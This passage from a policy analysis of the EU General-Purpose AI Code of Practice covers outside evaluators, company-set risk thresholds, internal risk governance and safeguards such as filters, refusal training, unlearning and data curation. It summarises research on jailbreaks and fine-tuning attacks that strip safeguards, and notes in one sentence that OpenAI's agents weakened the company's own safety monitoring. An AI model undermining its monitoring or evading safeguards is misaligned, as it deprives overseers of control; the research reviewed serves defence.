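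The second draft also addressed the fear of prior approval. A signatory had to take the assessors' findings into account, but it could reject their recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report on the model. This protected companies from assessors' mistakes, but also let them release a model against assessors' advice.

Where the second draft required outside assessors, it set fairly strong terms for their work. Assessors needed relevant expertise, adequate information security and sufficient independence from the provider. The provider had to give them enough time and access and let them report their results independently, and it could not retaliate by cutting off their access. The draft also encouraged, but did not require, outside reviews of a company's wider approach to risk, which was the closest it came to the survey's external assessment of testing procedures.

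The third draft reversed some of this narrowing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, thought the Code's safeguards overall had become much weaker since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The industry group DOT Europe complained that compulsory assessment "unfortunately remains in the new draft", as Kroet reported. Their agreement on what the draft required is more convincing because the two organisations wanted opposite things.

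Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter contains the final version of the requirement. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must ensure that independent external evaluators test their models, unless one of two exemptions applies. This requirement is narrower than the one in the first draft. The second draft also exempted some models that added no new risk, but it compared them with any such model already on the EU market, whereas the final text requires a comparison with one that complies with the Code.

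The "similarly safe" exemption lets a provider make a small update without a full new evaluation. The provider must show that the new model is comparable to the compliant one, partly through their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If the company in the example compared the models using its weak biology test, it could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more dangerous, and the exemption would exclude the outside evaluators most likely to notice the mistake.

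Small changes could also accumulate. If each new model were compared only with the previous one and scored three percentage points higher, the fifth update would score 15 points above the original. The AI Office would need to check that providers do not compare successive models in this way.

The other exemption, for providers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, is reasonable in a young field. But it is open to abuse, because a provider that starts looking a week before launch probably won't find one and could then claim the exemption.

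### The case for and against a compulsory requirement

Opponents had a respectable legal argument. The AI Act does not explicitly require outside evaluation, and Recital 114 refers to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Elias Papadopoulos, director of policy at the technology lobby group DOT Europe, therefore argued that the third draft went beyond the Act. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, another such group, called the outside assessments "burdensome".

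*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* sets out the industry's case in more detail. The Bundestag lobby register (2025) shows that its author sent it to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The paper is unsigned but probably came from Microsoft, whose German subsidiary updated its own register entry that day. The end date of that version of the entry, given in the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), matches to the second the time stamp on the list containing the paper.

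The paper argued on practical grounds that compulsory outside assessment would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit, because there were few expert assessors, the science of evaluation was immature, and nobody had established how to tell whether an outside test was valid. It also opposed detailed qualifications for assessors, because rules set too early could exclude good people with unusual backgrounds.

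Under the paper's alternative, the Code would only have encouraged outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of its two main conditions applied. The alternative would not even have encouraged a large company with a dangerous new model to bring in outside assessors if it had a strong internal team.

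The paper also objected on security grounds to the emphasis on white-box and grey-box access, which let evaluators see all or some of a model's internals. The Decoder had pointed out that testers would gain deep technical knowledge of leading models and would have to keep it confidential.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, made the opposite case. Lisa Soder worked at the think tank Interface and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They compared internal testing to model providers writing and grading their own tests. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit incentives had undermined reliable assurance. EU law already requires independent checks of products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms.

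They also argued that outside assessment would help smaller businesses. A large car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds a product on a leading model usually has to accept the provider's terms. An independent assessment would give these businesses evidence about the model, so they would not each have to investigate it themselves.

Soder and Oueslati argued that requiring outside assessments would ease the shortage of evaluators by creating demand and encouraging new organisations to enter the market. They proposed making assessment compulsory unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to support evaluators with grants and expand their own testing capacity.

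The case for a requirement is stronger, at least for models with new capabilities. However expert an internal team is, its employer still has an interest in launching the model, and an exemption for failed searches already deals with the shortage. The legal objection is also weaker against a code that companies can decline to sign. Neither side's paper gives a figure for the cost. Soder and Oueslati call it minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. That is plausible for a few weeks of testing but less certain for repeated evaluations of many risks.

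### Deciding who is qualified

A year after the Code's publication, the AI Office was still working out how to judge outside evaluators. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The system would score evaluators on their knowledge of the relevant field, their skill in testing models, and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

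These criteria address the experts' two main worries about auditors, incompetence and conflicts of interest. Participants responded positively but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. Independence is hard to score when a small evaluation firm earns much of its income from a few AI companies. The AI Office published its report on 21 October and described its views as subject to change.

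The AI Office had selected 20 organisations for the workshop, partly for their experience in conducting high-quality evaluations. Some experienced evaluators therefore exist, although 20 organisations may not have enough specialists to test every major model for every risk.

Work on common methods has also been slow. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting at which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guidance. The network includes public institutes from nine countries and the EU. It finished the guidance almost two years after the survey's respondents had complained about the lack of standard methods, and its members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate AI agents.

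### Why assessments of biological risk are hard to compare

In its October 2026 report on biological risks, GovAI found that providers used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A baseline is what evaluators compare a model with, and the choice of baseline can change the result.

Suppose two companies each test a new model, and 30% of novices can write a sound laboratory plan with either one. The first company compares this with the 10% success rate of novices who have only the internet, and reports that its model triples the rate. The second compares it with the 25% success rate of novices who use its previous model, and reports that the new model raises the rate by a fifth. The second company's model looks far safer, although both models help novices equally well.

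GovAI identified two other gaps. Evaluations have concentrated on the version of a model that the general public uses, and have covered "trusted access" programmes less consistently. These programmes, which might give approved scientists a version with fewer restrictions, can change a model's biological risk. It is also hard to see how companies monitor new findings about biological risk, pass them to senior staff and respond to them.

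The report recommends that providers assess trusted access separately, publish how well their safeguards resist misuse, and report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks. A standard format would be particularly useful because it would let the AI Office compare companies without repeating their tests. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

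Even with a common format, companies would still make choices that affect the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. An outside check of the testing procedure could make a single company's choices visible in much the same way. In the example, it would reveal that staff had stopped after one attempt per question.

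### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing before release was already under way when the Code's drafting began. Uuk and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that the company had submitted for outside red-teaming. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that since then, evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment.

Evaluators who can only send questions to a finished model miss risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. For example, they would have had little chance of noticing when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

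In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These embedded evaluators would be able to examine training, evaluation and deployment. GovAI recommends that they work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It also argues that working inside a company allows stronger security controls, which partly addresses the industry's concern about leaks.

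Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may find it harder to stay independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, sets conditions to protect their independence. It states that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control, and companies should host several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators such as Apollo Research would gain work from being embedded in companies, but the conditions would also rule out some profitable relationships.

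Governments may send evaluators too. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The Commission can also run its own evaluations, although its small staff limits how many it can do.

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications evaluators need, whether they should see training data and models that a company uses only internally, and when the company may delay or redact their findings. Its published questions do not cover what a company must do when evaluators find a serious danger. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions, and GovAI wants clear procedures for escalating such findings.

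## Limits on acceptable risk, and who in the company enforces them

Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and make the company act on that decision. The 76 experts rated intolerable risk thresholds, which would set the limit in advance, and risk-focused governance structures, which would make particular people in the company responsible for staying within it. Uuk and colleagues recommend both, and the final Code contains a version of each. However, the experts rated thresholds set by a third party, while the Code requires each company to set its own.

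### Red lines set by a third party

In the survey, a threshold was a red line that a regulator, a standards organisation or another third party would set for a model's risk or capabilities. Companies would check their models against it and make technical, legal and organisational preparations so they could halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed it.

Those preparations matter because a sudden stop could be difficult. A hospital might rely on the model, customers might sue over broken contracts, and engineers would need a way to shut down every running copy.

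Multiple experts thought thresholds could help, especially against CBRN risks and risks to infrastructure. Some expected thresholds to lead to useful norms and procedures inside AI companies. Several stressed that the law should define the red lines and that third parties should carry out the evaluations.

Several experts also thought it would be hard to define a threshold for bias or harm to democracy. A regulator could forbid any model that enables novices to make a nerve agent, and evaluators could test for that. But most models probably have some bias, such as rating job applications slightly lower when the applicant has a foreign-sounding name. A threshold of zero could block nearly all of them, and any other number would look arbitrary.

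Multiple experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt development after exceeding a risk limit, even though the survey told the experts to assume a legal requirement and a competent regulator.

Individual experts also said that checking thresholds could become a box-ticking exercise, and that it is unclear how to apply them to open-source models, which a company cannot take back. One expert pointed out that the best systems for attack might also be the best for defence. Halting a model that is good at finding software flaws could therefore deprive defenders of a useful tool.

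### What 166 experts said about thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined these questions in more detail in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, using an expert survey and a public consultation run between August and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited to the survey, 166 took part. Most invitations went to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest to AI researchers outside that network. About 22% of those who stated their sector worked in the private sector, compared with 8% from industry in the 76-expert survey.

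Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the answers. Every question was optional, and between 112 and 161 people answered each one. The clearest result concerned who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
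| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that AI companies alone should choose risk thresholds scored lowest in the survey. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). But they mildly opposed leaving the choice to governments alone, so they might not have endorsed a red line that a regulator set without consulting anyone.

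Respondents agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes (1.13), as their answers about what should follow a breach show:

| Type of threshold | What it limits | What a company should do if a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computation used in training | Assess the risks further (0.97) |
| Capability | What the model can do, considered together with its safeguards | Add safeguards (1.23), or pause if it cannot add adequate ones (0.83) |
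| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Pause development and deployment (1.27) |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Examine the model further before deployment (1.49) |

On average, respondents were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against deploying any model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because current methods for estimating risk are unreliable. A red line avoids part of this problem because evaluators only have to establish what a model can do, without estimating how likely someone is to misuse it.

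Respondents were most divided on the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute. Their answers averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.97. A split of 64% somewhat agreeing and 36% somewhat disagreeing would give almost the same figures.

Supporters said that compute is easy to measure and easy for outsiders to verify. Critics said that companies can game it and that better training methods soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and the AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP only selects models for heavier duties. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to choose which models need closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79).

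Respondents also reached no consensus on how to choose a particular level. For risk thresholds, they gave similar, fairly weak support to expert opinion (0.63), comparisons with other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). For capability thresholds, they preferred threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm (1.05). But they also agreed that many risks have no consensus threat model (1.06).

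Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool. They acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, though some participants questioned this. The results are therefore better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them.

The study appeared in August 2025, a month after the final Code. Its acknowledgements include Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Markus Anderljung, who all helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so some of the Code's drafters may have known the results earlier.

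### How the Code leaves the limit to each company

Companies had begun promising to set their own risk limits before the drafting started. Uuk and colleagues note that sixteen leading AI companies committed to safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk at a 2024 summit in Seoul. By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had committed in their frameworks to pause if a model exceeded a capability threshold and the company could not add adequate safeguards.

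The first draft of the Code required a similar framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A later draft, written before the May 2025 deadline and summarised by the legal research service Lexis+, called for providers to define when safeguards make a risk acceptable and to separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers of risk.

Under the European Commission's third draft, signatories would compare their risk analysis with criteria they had defined in advance, and use the comparison "to inform" their decision about whether to proceed. Hugging Face welcomed these criteria in *EU AI Act* because they would make release decisions more transparent.

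The final text is firmer. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues wrote that signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, a signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

This is fairly close to the halt that the experts rated, since it covers development as well as release. But the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it can resume once new safeguards have brought the risk down. The Code also does not require a company's framework to include preparations for a sudden halt.

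The Code does restrict how companies set their tiers:

- The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, although companies may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk.
- At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
- The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
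- The company must add a safety margin, for example because tests may underestimate a model or users may get around its safeguards.

A company may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks the Code specifies: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This partly resolves the experts' difficulty, because a company does not have to define a tier for bias. But it does need a measurable tier for manipulation, even though manipulation can harm elections in ways that are hard to measure.

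Suppose two companies use the same biology test, and each has a model that answers 60% correctly. Company A requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a tier that starts at 50%, so it must add them or hold the model back. Company B requires them only once a model reaches a tier that starts at 70%. It adds a five-point safety margin to its model's score, but the resulting 65% is still below that tier, so it releases the model without further safeguards.

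Both companies could comply with the Code if they justified their tiers. If a third party had set a red line at 50%, both would have had to halt.

### The arguments over who should choose

Nobody yet knows exactly where the limits should be, which is a good reason to leave them to companies. The 166 experts agreed that it was unclear which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and that weaknesses in current evaluations made capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). A regulator that set a numerical limit too early might choose a test that soon became outdated. Companies know their own models well and can revise a tier faster than a standards organisation can update a standard.

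The law also gave the drafters little guidance, since Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no acceptable level of risk. Strict common limits in a voluntary code might have led more companies to refuse to sign.

The main argument against company-set limits is that they make competitive pressure worse. A company with a strict limit may have to stop while a rival with a looser one continues, so every company has a reason to set its limit just above the risk its next model poses. A common limit would remove much of this pressure, because rivals would have to stop at the same point.

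Company-set limits can also obscure how much risk the public has to bear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". A company can avoid that decision by basing its tiers on capabilities. For example, it can commit to stopping once a model answers half the biology questions correctly without saying whether it accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a thousand or one in a million.

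The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates can be words such as "moderate". In the threshold survey, private-sector respondents were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on levels of risk (−0.08), while other respondents favoured it (0.70).

Setting the criteria in advance gives some protection. Providers must compare their risk estimates with predefined criteria, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They must finalise their framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. If Company B's next model scored 72%, the company could still raise its tier to 80%, but it would have to record how and why it changed the framework, and the AI Office would then have good reason to ask questions.

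Shared limits across companies seem worth having for the few dangers that evaluators can already test reasonably well, such as help with biological weapons. A panel like the one the 166 experts favoured could set and regularly update them. For bias and harm to democracy, letting companies set their own limits is more defensible because there is too little agreement on what to measure.

The drafters could have used precaution to justify some common limits. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final text both recognise the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete evidence is no reason to ignore a risk. But both apply the principle to identifying risks and do not mention it as a basis for deciding how much risk to accept.

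### Who is responsible inside the company

The 76 experts rated structures modelled on organisations that manage dangerous work reliably. These structures included board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, rules requiring several people to authorise a decision, and internal auditors who report directly to the board.

Many experts thought these structures would help, and several called them a necessary foundation. But several doubted that they worked in practice, and one cited finance, where they had often been gamed by companies or been ineffective. Another said they needed to "have teeth". Others worried about bureaucracy, slower innovation and a false sense of security. Uuk and colleagues concluded that experts considered internal measures less effective without independent oversight.

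Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities. The last column shows an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient for a large company:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
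| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

This closely resembles the "three lines of defence" model that one expert recommended. Under it, managers handle the risks their own work creates, separate risk staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. The separation matters because a head of research who wants to launch an AI model is poorly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as putting one board member in charge of oversight.

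Commitment 8 of the Code covers risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit. It leaves out ethics boards and authorisation by several people, both of which the survey's pilot had ranked near the bottom.

It is less certain whether these roles have real power. Commitment 8 does not give the chief risk officer the power to block a release, and the Code has no rule for whose view prevails if the chief risk officer and the head of research disagree about a model. The company must explain to the AI Office how it made the decision, but a dissenting risk officer would have a stronger position with a right to take the dispute to the board before launch.

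The Code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum. The survey had included a separate measure under which companies would devote a significant share of their staff and computing power to safety. Some experts expected companies to game that measure, because it is hard to define what counts as safety work. The Code's wording is harder to game through accounting, but it is also harder to enforce.

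Finally, companies must promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns. The third draft already had the same three parts, on responsibilities, resources and culture.

In October 2026, more than a year after publishing the Code, the European Commission issued a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities, because they need the most clarification, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies the EU legal principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect, so a company could hardly comply by appointing a chief risk officer who never sees the test results. The report's checklist and priorities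 are recommendations and do not add a power of veto.

### Whether companies would stop

The experts' doubt about halting is hard to test. Companies' promises to pause do not settle the question, because a company that sets its own limit can also raise it. Nor would a voluntary delay, because the company could choose when to pause, for how long and which work to continue. A red line would remove most of those choices, and a model might cross it just before an important launch.

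A better test would be a case in which a company crossed its own limit, found no adequate safeguard and stopped until it had one. The AI Office might not hear of such a case if the company abandoned the model before release, because signatories only have to file a report on a model when they place it on the market. The Office could still ask, since signatories must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and provide that information on request.

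## Filters, customer checks and removal of dangerous knowledge

Under the Code, a company can release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The 76 experts rated several safeguards that act on the model itself or on who can use it. Of these, only input and output filtering is among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend. Later research has largely confirmed the experts' doubts about refusal training and unlearning. It has also shown that developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, and that this is cheaper than several experts expected.

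### Where each safeguard acts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a virus more dangerous. Five of the measures in the survey could get in the way:

| Measure | When it acts | How it works | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Before training | The company removes documents on dangerous virology, so the model never learns from them | The same information elsewhere, such as on the web |
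| Refusal training ("harmlessness training" in the survey) | After the main training | People or another model compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred ones, such as a refusal, more likely | The model's knowledge |
| Unlearning | After the main training | Further training disrupts the unwanted knowledge and tries to preserve the rest | Often, traces from which the knowledge can return |
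| Input and output filtering | During use | A separate program scores requests and answers, and blocks those above a cut-off | The model's knowledge |
| Know-your-customer checks | Before access | The company verifies who the user is | Misuse by people who pass the check |

Filters and customer checks work only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model without an account or a filter. Data curation, refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, so their effects carry over to every copy, but anyone with a copy can try to undo them by training the model further.

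### Filters suit dangers that are easy to define

The experts were much more confident in filtering against CBRN risks than against harm to democracy. In the comments that Uuk and colleagues summarise, multiple experts explained that harmful content is easier to define in weapons and cybersecurity. For example, a viral genome sequence can be compared with a list of dangerous pathogens. No such list exists for political manipulation, and people with different politics would disagree about what belongs on it. Some experts worried that a filter that blocks too much would restrict free speech.

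The experts also expected filters to stop ordinary users more reliably than determined attackers. Several saw another benefit in monitoring records, which companies can study for patterns of misuse to improve their safeguards. But these records contain private conversations, and experts raised concerns about data protection.

Anthropic tested filters on a version of Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance, and raised the cost of running the model by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them using the same approach on every level.

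These results fit what the experts said about both ordinary users and determined attackers. They also show why false alarms matter. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them for help with a weapon. A filter with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 96 of those 100 but also refuse about 38,000 harmless requests, or roughly 400 for every dangerous one it stopped. These refusals would mostly affect people such as virologists, whose legitimate questions look most like the forbidden ones.

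Even a better filter would do little about bias, because bias rarely shows in a single answer. The experts' 2024 judgement on filtering has therefore held up well, including their view of where filters would fail.

### Refusal training and unlearning are easy to undo

Refusal training teaches a model how to behave. The survey's description mentioned two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the main model directly on people's comparisons.

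Multiple experts thought such training helped with harmful language and discrimination in everyday conversations. Many thought it was not enough on its own, because determined users can get around it. Several described it as a superficial "mask" that leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Some pointed out that people disagree about what counts as harm, partly for cultural reasons, so it is unclear whose preferences the model should learn.

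The experts were even more doubtful about unlearning. They called it immature and expected people to recover the removed knowledge, particularly from models they could download. Several feared that unlearning would also remove useful knowledge. For example, removing knowledge of how viruses spread may make a model worse at explaining vaccines. The experts thought unlearning was more promising for specific dangers than for bias, which is not a separate body of facts that a developer could remove.

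*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) largely confirms these doubts. It reports that safeguards added after the main training have tended to fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the model's parameters. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves, much like the mask the experts described. *Deep Ignorance* also describes existing unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to major side effects and hard to evaluate.

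Their own experiments included circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when the model processes harmful material. It worked about as well as data curation against people who could only send the model questions, but its protection quickly faded when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that trained such a model further on its own documents might accidentally remove the safeguard.

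The experts' low rating of unlearning methods looks right for models that anyone can download. These methods can still be useful as one layer of protection for a model that the provider keeps on its own computers.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data curation received middling ratings in the survey. Several experts doubted that companies could sort vast amounts of text without making the model less capable. Some warned that a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. Others noted that much scientific information has both good and bad uses.

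O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several language models from scratch, with and without material related to biological threats. Their most selective filter first searched every document for terms on a list, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they concerned dangerous biology or only used some of the same words. Both steps together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

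The researchers tested the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. The table compares the two approaches:

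| Situation | Data curation | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone only asks questions | Works | Works, slightly better on multiple-choice questions |
| Someone trains the model on unrelated text | Still works | Soon stops working |
| Someone trains the model on relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Someone gives the model a text containing the answer | Fails | Works |
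| Someone combines relevant training and such a text | Fails | Fails |

A model that can search the web may find the information its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search, so the model would add less. They also found that curation and circuit breaking together withstood some attacks better than either did alone.

Although ten thousand steps is a large improvement, it is still not a large obstacle. The attack used 300 million tokens of text, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, but they think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the harmless collection and test questions that the study used.

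The models were also small. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/440 of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. One expert in the survey had expected data curation to become less effective as models advanced. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence against this from experiments in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

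The result was less encouraging for a much larger model. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the new model's gain (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

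The type of danger probably explains much of the difference. Advanced virology appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can find and remove most of it. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which models learn from ordinary software and customers want them to have. One expert had made a similar point about unlearning, saying that a model's capabilities are not cleanly separable. Moonshot's result is still useful for a model that can never be recalled, but a model that scores 81% is still a very capable hacking tool.

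Deleting offensive text from training data looks less effective against bias than many of the experts seem to have assumed. More of them strongly agreed that data curation would reduce bias than said the same of any other measure, but when other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Toxic language is not the same as discrimination, though, and a company might still reduce bias by adding better data about neglected groups.

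O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models false information about biological threats. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, possibly because even false texts made them more familiar with the subject.

### Customer checks and wider access for verified users

Multiple experts thought know-your-customer checks could help against deliberate attacks that target infrastructure or use CBRN weapons, particularly attacks by less sophisticated people. Having to prove their identity may deter criminals from seeking help from a model.

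Many experts were still sceptical of customer checks. Uuk and colleagues report concerns that states and skilled criminals could get past the checks, that some communities would lose access, and that collecting identity documents would invade people's privacy. Checks also don't address unintended harm. Some experts cited banks' customer checks as a success, while others pointed to the limits of those checks.

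The most serious objection, which concerned models that people run on their own computers, has become stronger since the survey. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues put downloadable models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. By December 2026 the gap was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A criminal who fails an identity check may therefore need to wait only a few months for a similarly capable model that requires no check. The delay can still help if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

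Companies also use customer checks to give trusted people more access. Individual experts had suggested this kind of tiered access in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which security professionals verify their identity so that safeguards interrupt their legitimate work less often. This could reduce the number of requests that filters wrongly refuse. If a filter wrongly refuses 38,000 requests and half come from researchers whom the company could verify, the company could allow those 19,000 without relaxing the filter for everyone else.

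Data curation could work in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without sensitive biological knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. The model's ability to use text it is given is a weakness when anyone can supply that text, but it would be useful here.

Verified access also concentrates risk, because one stolen or dishonestly obtained account may give access to a model with fewer restrictions. GovAI found that companies have also evaluated such versions less consistently. The few experts who marked customer checks as infeasible were too pessimistic about whether companies could run them. It is much less clear how much misuse the checks prevent, and the doubts raised in the survey about this still apply.

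### Why the Code leaves the choice to providers

The drafters of the Code named more of these measures over time, but never made any of them compulsory:

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filtering | Only "safeguards placed around the model" | Named | Named | Named |
| Refusal training | Only "behavioural modifications" | Named | Named | Named |
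| Data curation | Not named | Named | Named | Named |
| Unlearning | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Customer checks | Not named | Access for "vetted users" | Access for "vetted users" | Access for "vetted users" |

The European Commission's first draft of the Code of Practice gave only broad classes of safeguards, and some participants asked which specific safeguards the Code would require. The chairs responded in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with a list that signatories were "encouraged to consider". They explained that the field had few established solutions, and that a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". They preferred to specify the outcome and let providers decide how to achieve it.

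The European Commission's third draft would have required signatories to implement safeguards "as necessary" to make the risk acceptable, but its list of safeguards still consisted of examples. The final version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has eight examples joined by "and/or", including newer ideas such as protocols for AI agents and defences against models that undermine their own safeguards. A provider could present unlearning as a change to the model's behaviour or as an "emerging" safeguard.

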